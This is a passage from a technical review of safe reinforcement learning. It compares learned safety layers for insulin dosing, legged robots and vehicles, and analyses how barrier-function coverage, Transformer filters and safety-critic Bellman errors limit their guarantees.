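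Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, combine a similar least-squares adaptation with a margin that depends on the forecast's past errors. They tested it on simulated machines with hidden differences in properties such as friction. Such a margin would make the diabetes layer more cautious where it forecasts badly, but the target range leaves little room for one. A margin of 40 at both ends would leave only forecasts between 110 and 140 acceptable.

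### Penalties instead of a ban

When the reading is 80 or above, the layer takes the insulin doses that the controller rates most probable and pairs each with every meal size. It flags a pair if the forecast drops below 80 at any point in the next two hours or rises above an upper threshold, which is somewhat below 180. It then lowers the probability of the flagged options:

$$\pi_{\text{shielded}}(a \mid s) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\, e^{-\beta} \quad \text{for a flagged action } a$$

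The other options keep their original weights, and the software then rescales all the weights to add up to one. Kwon and colleagues used validation data to choose a penalty $\beta$ of 5, 10 or 15 for each algorithm.

If the controller gives a risky dose a probability of 90 per cent and a safe one 10 per cent, setting $\beta = 5$ lowers the risky dose's probability to 5.7 per cent. Setting $\beta = 10$ lowers it to 0.04 per cent.

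The penalties cancel out when every option is penalized. If glucose is at 200, it will still be above 180 five minutes later whatever the dose, so the rule as published flags every option it checks. A sensible correction and an overdose that would cause low glucose two hours later then keep the same relative odds as before. The yes-or-no cost in the retests of the 2018 layer had a similar fault.

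The layer makes forecasts only for the controller's most probable doses, so it cannot flag any others. If one of these unchecked doses has a probability of 1 per cent and the layer flags all the other doses with $\beta = 5$, its probability rises to 60 per cent. When glucose is between 70 and 180 mg/dL, a fixed rule reduces this risk by penalising every dose above the smallest, but the layer has no such rule above 180 mg/dL.

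Kwon and colleagues prove a probabilistic guarantee that depends on a bound on the forecast error. Suppose that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, the forecast is at most $\varepsilon$ too high throughout the two hours. If the lowest forecast value is at least $70 + \varepsilon$, the true value then stays at or above 70 with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This result adds a probability to the margin rule of the 2018 layer.

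They did not measure $\alpha$ for their margin of 10, and the errors on new patients suggest that it is large. The theorem covers doses that the layer permits, but the working layer forbids none. $\alpha$ also applies to all the doses assessed, not only those that pass. If 10 forecasts in 1,000 are badly optimistic and the layer passes 200 doses, all 10 could be among those 200, making 5 per cent of the approved doses unsafe.

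A strict ban would still depend on the forecast. *Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2025) tested a layer that cuts a failing dose to the largest one that passes, or to zero. The three virtual adults still spent 1.7, 7.6 and 9.1 per cent of the time below 70 mg/dL. The layer skips the forecast when glucose is high and rising, which is when large doses are most likely.

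### Why the forecasts stop below 80

Kwon and colleagues' safety layer turns off its forecasts and relies on the controller when glucose is from 60 up to 80 mg/dL. Below 60, a fixed rule recommends about 15 grams of carbohydrate and uses penalties to block insulin. They say they turned off the forecasts in the 60 to 80 range because the model is sensitive to small amounts of noise near the boundary, which made the layer issue repeated, unnecessary corrections such as more rescue food.

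The test could not have worked in this range anyway, because any forecast that starts at a reading of 75 has a lowest point of at most 75, so every option fails. A useful check here would have to compare how quickly each option raises glucose.

The clinical limit of 70 mg/dL lies inside the gap. If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute, it drops from 80 to 60 in ten minutes, which leaves time for about two decisions. The cap on doses still applies down to 70, and the simulator blocks insulin below that. These rules limit new insulin but don't affect doses already given. The patient needs to eat, and whether the controller recommends food depends on what it learned from a different patient.

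The rescue rule needs an accurate sensor but no forecast. The simulated sensor can read up to 10 per cent high, so a true value of 55 can appear as 60.5, which does not trigger the rule.

### Gains, and what came with them

The table shows how the layer changed the new patients' time in range, in percentage points. The last column covers type 2 patients without a pump and shows the change in their glucose variability (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean), where an increase is harmful.

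| Algorithm | Type 1 | Type 2, pump | Type 2, no pump | Variability, type 2, no pump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.70 | +13.54 | +5.17 | −2.83 |
| CUP | −0.22 | +4.22 | +3.66 | −3.85 |
| FOCOPS | +3.07 | +3.48 | +5.44 | −1.53 |
| CRPO | +7.83 | +7.96 | +11.80 | −7.28 |
| PPO-Lag | +8.05 | +14.15 | +4.46 | +4.39 |
| RCPO | +6.90 | +12.73 | +0.93 | +4.95 |
| TRPO-Lag | +5.79 | +4.13 | +0.67 | +5.49 |
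| PCPO | −0.14 | +2.00 | +2.92 | −0.49 |

Kwon and colleagues report that two strong baselines, CPO and PPO-Lag, gained 13–14 percentage points of time in range in type 2 patients with a pump. That is more than three extra hours a day, and it brought the totals to 95 and 93 per cent. In the other patients, the same controllers gained between 4 and 8 points.

Even these averages may be too high. In a separate test of how well patients follow advice, the gains at full compliance across all three types were 3.5 points for CPO and 5.6 for PPO-Lag, compared with averages of 7.8 and 8.9 from the table. The paper does not explain the difference. The gain of 11.80 for CRPO is also doubtful, because its reported spread is exactly zero over what should be three runs, which suggests that only one run counted.

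The layer intervened in about three in ten decisions for most controllers. These interventions also lead the controllers into states that did not occur in their training. Kwon and colleagues don't report the layer's effect on the original training patients, so it may have offset the harm from the change of patients, or it may improve these controllers for any patient.

The clearest harm is the higher glucose variability with PPO-Lag, RCPO and TRPO-Lag in patients without a pump. Kwon and colleagues attribute it to rescue meals, which raise glucose suddenly, and consider it a trade-off for preventing severe lows. That is plausible for PPO-Lag, whose low-glucose events fell from 17.4 to 9.4 per cent. It is less plausible for RCPO, whose time in range rose by less than one percentage point while its high-glucose events rose from 0.1 to 2.1 per cent.

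The study also compared the learned layer with fixed rules modelled on those in commercial pumps. The rules block insulin when glucose is low or falling and force a correction when it is very high. They usually reduced time in range because they made patients' glucose swing from low to high. With PPO-Lag in type 1, for example, time in range was 78.7 per cent with no layer, 73.2 with the rules and 85.8 with the learned layer. But the rules left fewer low-glucose events than the learned layer in 21 of the 24 combinations of algorithm and diabetes type. With CPO in type 1, low-glucose events fell from 12.4 per cent with no layer to 5.5 with the learned layer and 1.8 with the rules. The learned layer gives better overall control, but someone mainly concerned with avoiding lows might prefer the rules.

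The tests all ran in one simulator, which also generated the predictor's training data. The predictor is given the time and size of the next scheduled meal. Real patients also eat unannounced meals and experience acute stress, and Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that either could invalidate the predictor's forecasts.

### SAFTER: new obstacle courses for a robot

In *SAFTER*, Cinun and Hu (2026) measured a different kind of shift, with a simulated four-legged robot crossing a field of obstacles. Their safety filter, which has no learned parts, takes 120 laser distance readings, calculates how the robot would move if it began to stop now, and checks the clearance from every measured point at 20 moments over the next four seconds. It merges these 2,400 conditions and several others into a single constraint and corrects the action by projection.

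The learned parts are the navigation controller, which was trained with the filter in place, and a walking controller beneath it that turns speed commands into leg movements. The robot's body stayed the same, so only the obstacle layout changed.

The navigation controller trained on five layouts. The low-shift test kept their rows of obstacles, added more, and swapped the start and the goal. The medium-shift test narrowed the passages. The high-shift test narrowed them further and introduced new obstacle sizes and a square obstacle. With the filter on, the robot reached its goal in 98.8, 88.6 and 61.4 per cent of the 500 runs in the low-, medium- and high-shift tests, respectively. Every other run ended in a collision, a fall or contact with the outer wall. The success rate on the training layouts was 99.7 per cent.

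These figures are not comparable with the diabetes results, but they show that a filter that needs no training data can still leave the system vulnerable to shift. The strongest evidence comes from a variant that used the same filter but trained its controller with updates that ignored how the filter's projection changes an action. Its success rate under high shift was 6.2 per cent, compared with 61.4 per cent for the version without that change. If the filter's guarantee had held on that course, neither controller could have steered the robot into an obstacle.

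The guarantee applies to a simplified robot that receives corrections continuously. The real filter recalculates ten times a second, and the robot can move 0.2 metres between calculations at its top speed of 2 metres per second. The guarantee also doesn't cover hidden obstacles or errors by the walking controller. In the filter's model, the robot can stop from top speed within 0.25 metres. That requires an initial deceleration of 16 metres per second squared, more than 1.5 times gravitational acceleration, which a walking robot is unlikely to manage. Successful runs averaged only about 0.4 metres per second, so this braking assumption may explain few of the failures. Cinun and Hu do not break the failures down by cause.

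Two other variants did better than the main version under high shift. One replaced the closed-form correction with a numerical solver and succeeded in 67.4 per cent of runs, although it did worse under medium shift. The other dropped a training penalty for needing corrections and succeeded in 76.2 per cent, which suggests that such a penalty can reduce success in unfamiliar conditions. On a physical robot, which ran 30 trials on each of two courses, the main version succeeded in 73.3 per cent of trials on the first course and 76.7 per cent on the second. The best rival on each course succeeded in 63.3 and 16.7 per cent, respectively.

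## Layers learned from safe demonstrations: how dense the data must be

Kwon and colleagues based their insulin layer's margin on an error that was far too small for new patients, and their method had no rule for how much data was enough. Such a rule exists for one family of learned layers, those fitted to recordings of safe behaviour. *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Robey, Hu and colleagues, 2020) proves that a layer fitted this way works throughout a region if the recordings cover that region densely enough. The proof depends on an accurate model of how the plant moves, and the required density is usually unattainable for a plant with more than a few state variables.

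### Barrier functions

A barrier function $h$ assigns a number to every state $x$. The number is positive inside a safe region, zero at its edge and negative outside. The layer permits an action only if $h$ does not fall too quickly:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha(h)$$

Here $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$, and the simplest choice is $\alpha(h) = h$. Suppose a server room has a temperature limit of 27°C, $h$ is 27 minus the temperature, and time is measured in hours. At 25°C the room may warm by at most 2 degrees an hour, at 26.5°C by at most half a degree an hour, and at 27°C it may not warm at all. A room that starts below the limit therefore stays below it.

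A function qualifies as a barrier function only if some available action satisfies the condition in every state of the region. For a car heading towards a wall, the distance $d$ to the wall fails this test. At 10 metres per second and 5 metres from the wall, the distance shrinks by 10 metres per second at that instant whatever the brakes do, and the condition allows only 5. A function that works is

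$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

where $v$ is the speed and $b$ the greatest possible deceleration, so that $v^2/2b$ is the stopping distance. Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate. This keeps $h$ constant, and the condition holds wherever $h$ is zero or more. Those are the recoverable states, from which the car can still stop in time.

Robey and colleagues consider plants whose motion follows $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$, where $u$ is the action, $f$ the motion without it and $g$ its effect. The condition then becomes

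$$\nabla h(x) \cdot \big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

For a given state this is a linear constraint on the action, so a layer can enforce it by projection. A valid $h$ accounts for danger beyond the next step, as the stopping distance does for the car, whereas the 2018 layer forecasts only one step. Engineers can derive $h$ by hand for simple vehicles but have no general method for complicated plants, which is the reason to learn it.

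### Fitting the function to an expert's recordings

The data are pairs $(x_i, u_i)$, each a state and the action that an expert took in it while keeping the plant safe. The expert can be a person or an existing controller. Training looks for a function that meets three conditions:

$$h(x_i) \ge \gamma_{\text{safe}} \quad \text{at the safe samples}$$

$$h(x_i) \le -\gamma_{\text{unsafe}} \quad \text{at the boundary samples}$$

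$$\nabla h(x_i) \cdot \big(f(x_i) + g(x_i)u_i\big) + \alpha(h(x_i)) \ge \gamma_{\text{dyn}} \quad \text{at every demonstration}$$

Each $\gamma$ is a positive margin. The boundary samples form a shell around the demonstrated region. A computer draws these states and labels them unsafe, so nobody has to visit them. The third condition requires the expert's own action to satisfy the barrier condition by a margin, which establishes that a suitable action exists at that state. This is easier to meet when the action leads away from the edge, so Robey and colleagues recommend demonstrations of how to retreat from danger.

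The data need only one safe action per state, because the equations of motion give the effects of all the others. The 2018 layer had to learn the effects of actions, so its data had to vary the actions as well as the states.

The first two conditions can conflict near the shell, where $h$ would have to drop from $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$ to $-\gamma_{\text{unsafe}}$ over a very short distance. The method therefore exempts the safe samples closest to the shell from the first condition. This leaves a buffer, so the layer certifies a smaller region than the expert demonstrated.

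If $h$ is a weighted sum of fixed functions and $\alpha$ is linear, a standard solver can find the best weights. If $h$ is a neural network, training instead minimises the total amount by which samples fall short of their required margins.

### From the samples to every state

Training checks the conditions only at the samples. To extend them to the states in between, the proof uses the Lipschitz constant $L$, the greatest rate at which a quantity changes as the state changes. Let $q(x)$ be the left-hand side of the third condition, with the action held at $u_i$ while the state varies. If $q(x_i) \ge \gamma$ at a sample, then at any nearby state $x$

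$$q(x) \;\ge\; q(x_i) - L\lVert x - x_i \rVert \;\ge\; \gamma - L\lVert x - x_i \rVert$$

The right-hand side is nonnegative whenever $x$ lies within $\gamma/L$ of the sample. So if every state in the region lies within $\gamma/L$ of some sample, then in each state the action recorded at the nearest sample satisfies the condition.

The same argument with the signs reversed shows that $h$ is negative throughout the shell, provided the boundary samples are dense enough for their own margin and Lipschitz constant. The set where $h$ is zero or more then lies inside the demonstrated region, and a suitable action exists at every state in that set. A plant that starts in this set and receives only suitable actions never leaves it. This hard guarantee requires only a finite amount of data but, like the guarantee for Cinun and Hu's obstacle filter, assumes the layer corrects the action continuously.

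Rescaling $h$ does not help. If $\alpha$ is linear, multiplying $h$ by ten multiplies both the margin and the Lipschitz constant by ten, so $\gamma/L$ stays the same.

### Where the proof breaks

With a margin of 0.1 and a Lipschitz constant of 2, a state may lie at most 0.05 from the nearest sample. If a gap in the data leaves a state 0.08 away, the lower bound on $q$ there is 0.1 − 2 × 0.08 = −0.06. The condition may still hold at that state, but the proof does not establish it.

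The margin can also fall short. If $q$ reaches only 0.04 at one sample, the guarantee from that sample covers states up to 0.02 away instead of 0.05. Training can converge to a small average loss despite such a shortfall, so a small loss is not enough. A shortfall of exactly zero does show that every sample has its full margin, but the density and the Lipschitz constant still need separate checks.

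An underestimated Lipschitz constant is the hardest fault to detect. If the true value is 3, $q$ can fall to −0.05 at a distance of 0.05 from a sample, even though every sample has the required margin and no gap between samples is too wide. Computing the constant exactly for a neural network is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Multiplying the norms of the network's weight matrices gives a valid but very loose upper bound. A bound ten times too high shortens the permitted distance tenfold, which multiplies the number of samples by ten for every dimension of the state. The third condition is even harder to check because it contains the slope of $h$, so it requires a bound on how fast the slope changes. For neural networks, Robey and colleagues knew of no general way to get this bound except by sampling, which can miss steep places. Later methods avoid this weakness by verifying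 a whole region by machine.

### The number of samples

Suppose the states fill a cube with sides of length 1 and $n$ dimensions, and distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate. A sample then covers a small cube with sides of $2\gamma/L$, and an ideal grid needs

$$\left(\frac{L}{2\gamma}\right)^n$$

samples. With $\gamma = 0.1$ and $L = 2$ this is $10^n$. The table shows how long a plant that records one sample every five minutes would take to collect them, and what happens if the margin is half as large.

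| State variables | Samples, margin 0.1 | Recording time | Samples, margin 0.05 | Recording time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 8 hours | 400 | 33 hours |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3.5 days | 8,000 | 4 weeks |
| 4 | 10,000 | 5 weeks | 160,000 | 18 months |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 9.5 years | 64,000,000 | 600 years |

The data-centre controller of Zhan and colleagues takes about 80 numbers as input. Covering that input space at ten samples per dimension would require $10^{80}$ samples, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe.

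Even these figures understate the data needed, because a working plant does not visit its states in a grid. If samples fell at random, it would take about 14 million on average to put at least one in each of the million small cubes in six dimensions, and a state could still be twice the permitted distance from the nearest sample. The number also rises if the constant of 2 applies to straight-line distance. The corners of each small cube are then too far from its centre, so a grid in six dimensions needs 25 samples per side, or 244 million in all.

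Robey and colleagues call the exponential growth undesirable but argue that expert demonstrations concentrate on the small part of the state space that matters. That concentration reduces the number of samples needed, but the certified region shrinks along with the demonstrated region. An RL controller is usually used to find better ways of running the plant than the expert's, but this layer would keep it close to what the expert already did.

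A better choice of coordinates can save more samples. The state of two aircraft flying at the same height consists of six numbers, a position and a heading for each. But whether they are about to collide depends only on the second aircraft's position and heading relative to the first, which is three numbers. In the example above, going from six numbers to three would reduce a million samples to a thousand.

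### Tests in two and six dimensions

Robey and colleagues checked all the conditions of their theorem only in a two-dimensional example, in which both coordinates had to stay at or below 1. The expert, a controller with a known barrier function, followed three circles around the origin, with 80 samples on each, and many short paths leading towards the circles from outside and inside. Every state in the demonstrated ring was within 0.0167 of a sample. After training, the conditions held at all the samples.

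The certified region was a ring between about 0.23 and 0.40 from the origin, roughly half the area of the demonstrated ring and a tiny part of the true safe region. The layer treated the centre of the ring as unsafe, although the centre was further from the real limits than most of the ring. To avoid this, Robey and colleagues say that unsafe labels can be left out of such a pocket if the plant would have to pass through the certified region to get from the pocket to a real limit.

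The check was approximate because it took the slopes at each sample as that sample's Lipschitz constants, and a slope can be steeper a short distance away. The approximation is probably harmless in this example, because the functions were smooth sums of cosines and the samples were close together. It would be riskier with a large network and sparse data.

The six-dimensional test involved two simulated aircraft that had to stay at least 0.5 units apart. One data set came from 400 runs of an expert controller and another from people steering both aircraft in a web-based simulator. The team trained a network with two layers of 64 units on each data set, then started the aircraft at various points on a circle, facing each other on collision courses. Both learned functions steered them apart every time.

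The team did not verify the theorem's conditions in this test, so its evidence is limited to what it observed from a limited set of symmetrical starts. The expert controller relied on a barrier function that engineers had already derived by hand, so learning a copy of it is of little use. The human demonstrations support the method better because they needed no such function. The unsafe samples did require prior knowledge, because the team drew them from states in which the aircraft were less than 1.1 times the minimum distance apart.

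### Imperfect models and sensors

*Learning Hybrid Control Barrier Functions from Data* (Lindemann, Hu and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to machines whose state can change instantly, such as a walking robot when its foot hits the ground. The demonstrations must then cover these instant changes as well as the motion between them, and $h$ must still be zero or more immediately after each change.

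The original theorem assumes that the equations of motion and the sensor readings are exact. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, replaced this with known bounds on the errors. Their condition is

$$\nabla h \cdot (\hat f + \hat g u) + \alpha(h) - \lVert \nabla h \rVert \big(\Delta_F + \Delta_G \lVert u \rVert\big) - C\Delta_X \ge 0$$

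where $\hat f$ and $\hat g$ are the modelled motion, $\Delta_F$ and $\Delta_G$ bound the errors in them, and $\Delta_X$ bounds the error in the estimated state. $C$ is the Lipschitz constant of everything before the last term. The layer thus assumes the worst error that the bounds allow, which leaves it fewer permitted actions.

Sensing error also raises the number of samples needed, because the recorded states are uncertain. If a sensor reports the state on its original scale, the proof must cover the distance from each state to the nearest recorded sample plus the sensing error. With a permitted distance of 0.05 and a sensing error of 0.02, every state must lie within 0.03 of a recorded sample, and the ideal grid in six dimensions grows from 1 million samples to about 24 million. Once the sensing error reaches 0.05, no practical amount of data satisfies the theorem.

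Lindemann and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that had to keep to its lane. The state had four variables, including the car's distance from the planned path and the angle between its heading and the path. Measuring these relative to the path instead of the map reduced the data needed, since all straight roads then look alike. The expert was a conventional steering controller, and the demonstrations came from a left turn.

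The recordings contained no unsafe states, and the team had no easy way to construct a boundary around the recorded states. They instead used software to find states at the edge of the data, meaning those that were among the 200 nearest neighbours of few other states. This relabelled 40 per cent of the recorded states as unsafe, although the expert had driven through all of them safely. A boundary made this way follows the limits of the data and may be far from the edge of the road.

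With exact knowledge of the state, the car had one collision on a course that was absent from the training data. In a second version, a neural network estimated the distance from the path using a dashboard camera, and the car followed the path less closely than the expert, which still had exact measurements. The team assumed a camera error of at most 0.1 and enforced a margin of 0.01 on the motion condition. With these values, even unlimited data can meet the theorem's density requirement only if the product of two Lipschitz constants is at most 0.1. This is a severe demand because one of the constants measures how much the camera image changes when the car moves. The team chose values for several other constants instead of deriving them from the trained function, and acknowledges that satisfying every constraint may not be possible in practice.

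### Accepting violations of a bounded size

One response to this burden is to allow violations and calculate how large they can be. Vlantis, Bridgeman and Zavlanos (2021) did this in *Failing with Grace* for a rectangular robot that moves between two rooms through a corridor. They trained the controller itself, without a separate safety layer, but their method addresses the same problem of what to do where demonstrations are sparse.

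The controller first learned to imitate 500 safe trajectories from a planning program. The software then divided the robot's possible positions and headings into boxes. For each box, it worked through the network one layer at a time to calculate a range containing every action the network could produce there. For example, if one input lies between 0.4 and 0.5 and another between 0.1 and 0.2, twice the first minus the second lies between 0.6 and 0.9. The software used the known equations of motion to turn the range of actions into a range of next positions. Any part of that range outside the safe region added a penalty, and further training reduced the penalties.

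These ranges cover every state in a box, so the bound does not depend on how close the nearest demonstration is. The number of boxes still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but a computer checks them, so a million boxes do not require nine years of running the plant. Vlantis and colleagues also split boxes only where a violation seemed possible. Their finest division had 6,990 boxes, about half as many as a uniform grid.

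For the three trained controllers, the volume of possible next states outside the safe region fell by 84.6, 54.4 and 30.9 per cent. The largest reduction came from the larger of two network designs with the finer boxes, but the penalties also differed in strength, so it is unclear how much the design mattered. All three controllers fitted the demonstrations slightly less well afterwards.

None of the volumes reached zero. Some of the remaining volume may not be real, since the calculated ranges are wider than the true ones, but the method cannot identify which part. The bound also covers only one step from a state inside the boxes, so it doesn't limit what happens after the robot has left them. This approach suits limits that can be slightly exceeded with little harm, such as a temperature limit exceeded by half a degree for a few minutes. It is less useful for a robot near a person, where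 even a small overlap is a collision.

### A Transformer trained on safe sequences

Both approaches need the equations of motion. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning Training through Transformers Filtering* (Fiorino, 2026), a doctoral dissertation from Turin, describes a filter that does not need them. It uses a Transformer, the usual neural network design for language models, which processes a sequence by weighing how each element relates to the others. The Transformer is trained only on sequences in which nothing went wrong. Given the states so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next action. The filter blocks every action whose probability is below a threshold, and an ordinary RL controller chooses among the rest.

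The first test used a five-by-five grid with two fixed traps and a third that moved every three steps among three cells. The training data were 325 different safe sequences of 25 steps, only four of which reached the goal. An RL controller then trained behind the filter for 35,215 steps without entering a trap, and it found the shortest route, which takes 8 steps. A controller trained only on the same sequences took 17 steps. In a separate test of almost 800,000 random steps, the filter again kept the agent out of the traps.

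In the terms of the coverage theorem, the 325 recordings are dense data in a small space, although Fiorino points out that they are a tiny fraction of the possible safe sequences. The danger depends only on the agent's cell and the moving trap's place in its nine-step cycle, which makes at most 225 situations. The recordings contain more than 8,000 steps, an average of about 36 for each situation, and an expert chose them to include as many different safe states and moves as possible.

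The second test used one simulated adolescent with type 1 diabetes, the most unstable patient in the simulator. The filter chose among 15 rates of insulin delivery and had to keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Its training data were 900 sequences of about 18 hours, during which glucose never left that range. That is almost two years of flawless control, which would be hard to obtain from a real patient.

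| | Training steps | Steps outside the safe range | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 1,083,000 | 245,859 | 22.7% |
| With the filter | 1,083,000 | 10,152 | 0.9% |

The filter removed 96 per cent of the unsafe steps, leaving about 14 unsafe minutes a day. After training, the controller kept glucose in range 99.5 per cent of the time without the filter. This is a strong result for a method with no model of the body, but it applies to the patient who supplied the data, eating the same two meals at the same times each day. The losses Kwon and colleagues measured on new patients suggest that the result could be much weaker for anyone else.

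The threshold is flawed because the filter always permits at least one action, even in a state where all of them are dangerous. The probabilities add up to 1, and the thresholds were 0.15 for the five moves on the grid and 0.05 for the 15 insulin rates. If every action were at or below its threshold, the total would be at most 0.75 in either case, so at least one action must be above it. Fiorino reports that the filter never ran out of permitted actions and suggests that the nature of the two tasks may be one reason, but the arithmetic alone guarantees this. The algorithm is designed to end the episode if no safe action remains, but that can never happen. A filter that scored each action separately, with no fixed total, could reject every action in such a state and call a backup controller.

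The probabilities reflect habit as well as safety. In the diabetes test, training rewarded the network for predicting the next rate in the recordings. If one rate follows a certain history 96 per cent of the time and four equally safe rates each follow it 1 per cent of the time, the filter will tend to block those four.

Fiorino acknowledges that the method has no formal guarantee and that poor coverage or hidden biases in the data can make the filter too cautious or unsafe. He also warns that large Transformers sometimes produce output that contradicts their training data, which here could mean approving a dangerous action. He leaves tests with many more state variables to future work.

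### What safe examples leave out

A state can be missing from safe recordings because it is dangerous or because the expert had no reason to go there, and it is impossible to tell which from the recordings alone. Barrier methods handle this by labelling a shell around the data as unsafe, and the Transformer filter handles it by giving unfamiliar actions a low probability. Fiorino illustrates the drawback with a cell that the moving trap occupies only part of the time. If the expert always avoids that cell, the filter will always block it, and the controller may never find the best route.

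Treating unfamiliar situations as unsafe is cautious, but a network must do this even in situations unlike its training data. The coverage theorem guarantees this within the shell, if its conditions hold. A Transformer has no comparable guarantee after a history unlike any in its training data, and may then assign a high probability to a dangerous action.

A recording can also look safe only because it ends too early. Suppose a car approaches a wall at 20 metres per second and the recording stops when it is 10 metres away. Every recorded state counts as safe because the car has not hit anything. But with a maximum deceleration of 8 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres to stop, so a collision is already certain. A network that learns only from sequences would learn to treat this approach as safe. The diabetes data have a milder form of this risk, because insulin delivered near the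 end of an 18-hour sequence keeps working after the recording stops. The tests were equally long, so they could not show whether low blood sugar followed.

Training a barrier function with a correct model of the car would expose the fault. The function must be positive in the recorded states and negative in the shell just beyond the last one, and the available braking must be able to keep the car from crossing from the positive region into the negative one. No available braking can do that, so if the samples are dense enough, all three conditions cannot hold together, and the training shortfall stays above zero however long the training runs.

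## Layers trained alongside the controller: what convergence gives

In the earlier example of a car 10 metres from a wall at 20 metres per second, the car hits the wall within 0.6 seconds even under full braking. A safety layer that acts every tenth of a second would record five steps that lead to a safe state and a sixth that leads to a collision. A network trained on those labels learns to reject an action only at the sixth step, when the car can no longer avoid the wall. A single transition shows whether the next state is safe, but not whether it is recoverable. Barrier functions get this information from equations of motion, while a safety critic has to learn it from experience, often while the controller is still learning too.

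### Labels made from later predictions

Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, trained a critic to estimate the chance of future failure with the rule

$$Q(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big]$$

Here $I(s)$ is 1 in a failed state and 0 elsewhere, $s'$ is the next state, and $a'$ is the controller's next action. The discount factor $\gamma$, which is below 1, gives later failures less weight. This is a Bellman equation, meaning that it relates a value to the value one step later.

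With $\gamma = 0.99$, the last state before the car's crash gets a value of 0.99. On the next pass through the data, the state before that gets 0.99 × 0.99, or 0.98. After six passes, the first state in the log has a value of 0.94. The critic can learn to distinguish braking from coasting if the logs start earlier, when braking could still have prevented the crash.

Unlike in supervised learning, the data contain the correct label only for the failure itself. Every other label comes from the network's own prediction for the next state, so most labels are wrong at first and keep changing as the network trains. Srinivasan and colleagues slowed these changes by taking the labels from a delayed copy of the network.

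The labels also depend on what the controller does next. If the log includes episodes from an untrained controller that acts at random, a crash can follow a careful action, and the critic then rates that action as dangerous. To avoid this, the team trained the critic on recent episodes in which the critic had already blocked the riskiest actions. The critic therefore determines which actions the robot takes, and those actions become its next training data. To keep the data informative, the team looked for actions whose estimated risk was just below the permitted threshold.

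Training had two phases, the first on an easier task where failures did no harm. A simulated four-legged robot learned to run at 0.3 metres per second and then, with the critic blocking actions, at 0.4. It fell about 5 per cent of the time in the second phase, and a robot without the critic fell about three times as often. A simulated hand that had to turn a cube dropped it less often with the critic than with any other method, but an unprotected controller became better at the task.

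Srinivasan and colleagues also proved that every controller in the second phase keeps its discounted chance of failure below the threshold. The proof needs four assumptions, which they made for the analysis but not for the experiments. The critic must be exact, and its data must cover everything the controller does later. Any possible transition into failure must have a probability above the threshold. Finally, every safe state must have an action that can lead to another safe state, an assumption that the car near the wall violates. In a system without randomness, this assumption makes every safe state recoverable, so a one-step check would be enough.

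### What is proved about convergence

For a single fixed controller $\pi$, there is a strong convergence result. Let $Q^\pi$ be the true value, and let one update replace every estimate with the right-hand side of the Bellman equation. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, restate the standard result that the largest error shrinks each time:

$$\max |Q_{\text{new}} - Q^\pi| \le \gamma \, \max |Q_{\text{old}} - Q^\pi|$$

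With $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of 1 falls below 0.01 after 459 updates, whatever the first estimates were.

The convergence guarantee assumes that each update covers every state and action and uses the exact average over possible next states. A neural network trained on logged steps doesn't update this way. Adjusting its weights for one state also changes its estimates for others, and states missing from the log never get an update of their own. If the controller is learning at the same time, $Q^\pi$ also changes, so the critic may be converging on the value of an earlier version of the controller.

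### How 0.001 becomes 0.1

Engineers usually can't measure the critic's error $\Delta = Q - Q^\pi$, because they don't know $Q^\pi$. They measure the Bellman error instead, which is the difference between the two sides of the equation. Substituting $Q = Q^\pi + \Delta$ and cancelling the terms in $Q^\pi$ leaves

$$\text{Bellman error}(s,a) = \Delta(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(s',a')\big]$$

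Suppose the Bellman error is never larger than $\varepsilon$ in size, and let $M$ be the largest size of $\Delta$. Then $M \le \varepsilon + \gamma M$, and so

$$M \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

A worst-case one-step inconsistency of 0.001 therefore allows an error of up to 0.1 when $\gamma = 0.99$. The bound is 0.01 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 1 when $\gamma = 0.999$, which is useless because an error in a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. A critic that has to warn earlier needs a larger $\gamma$, so its bound is weaker.

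Fujimoto and colleagues prove that, for any system and any controller, the error can be as large as the bound. Suppose a critic of future cost is 0.1 too low everywhere. The two sides of its Bellman equation differ by only 0.1 − 0.099 = 0.001, yet an action with an estimated cost of 0.05 has a true cost of 0.15. A safety layer with a threshold of 0.1, as in the Unrolling Safety Layer, would approve that action. If the errors were the same size but random in sign, the Bellman error would typically be about 0.1, a hundred times larger, so training exposes random errors much more readily than a shared bias.

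Critics that treat failure as the end of an episode are partly protected against a uniform bias, because the correct value at failure is known. The bias then produces a large Bellman error one step before failure. In states many steps from failure, it can still produce almost no Bellman error.

### A flat loss is weaker evidence than a small ε

The training loss is an average over recorded steps, but the bound depends on the worst case over all states and actions, recorded or not. A single step that is off by 0.5 makes $\varepsilon$ at least 0.5, however small the average. The loss can also level off well above zero.

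Missing data are a more serious problem. Suppose the log contains many steps that take a robot to the top of a ramp but none that show what happens beyond it, and every robot that goes over the top falls. The critic can assign zero risk to both the top and the far side. These estimates are consistent with every recorded step, so the loss is zero, but the true risk at the top is close to 1. Fujimoto and colleagues prove more generally that if the controller can get from a recorded state to a state-action pair missing from the data, some estimate satisfies the Bellman equation at every recorded step and is still wrong at one of them.

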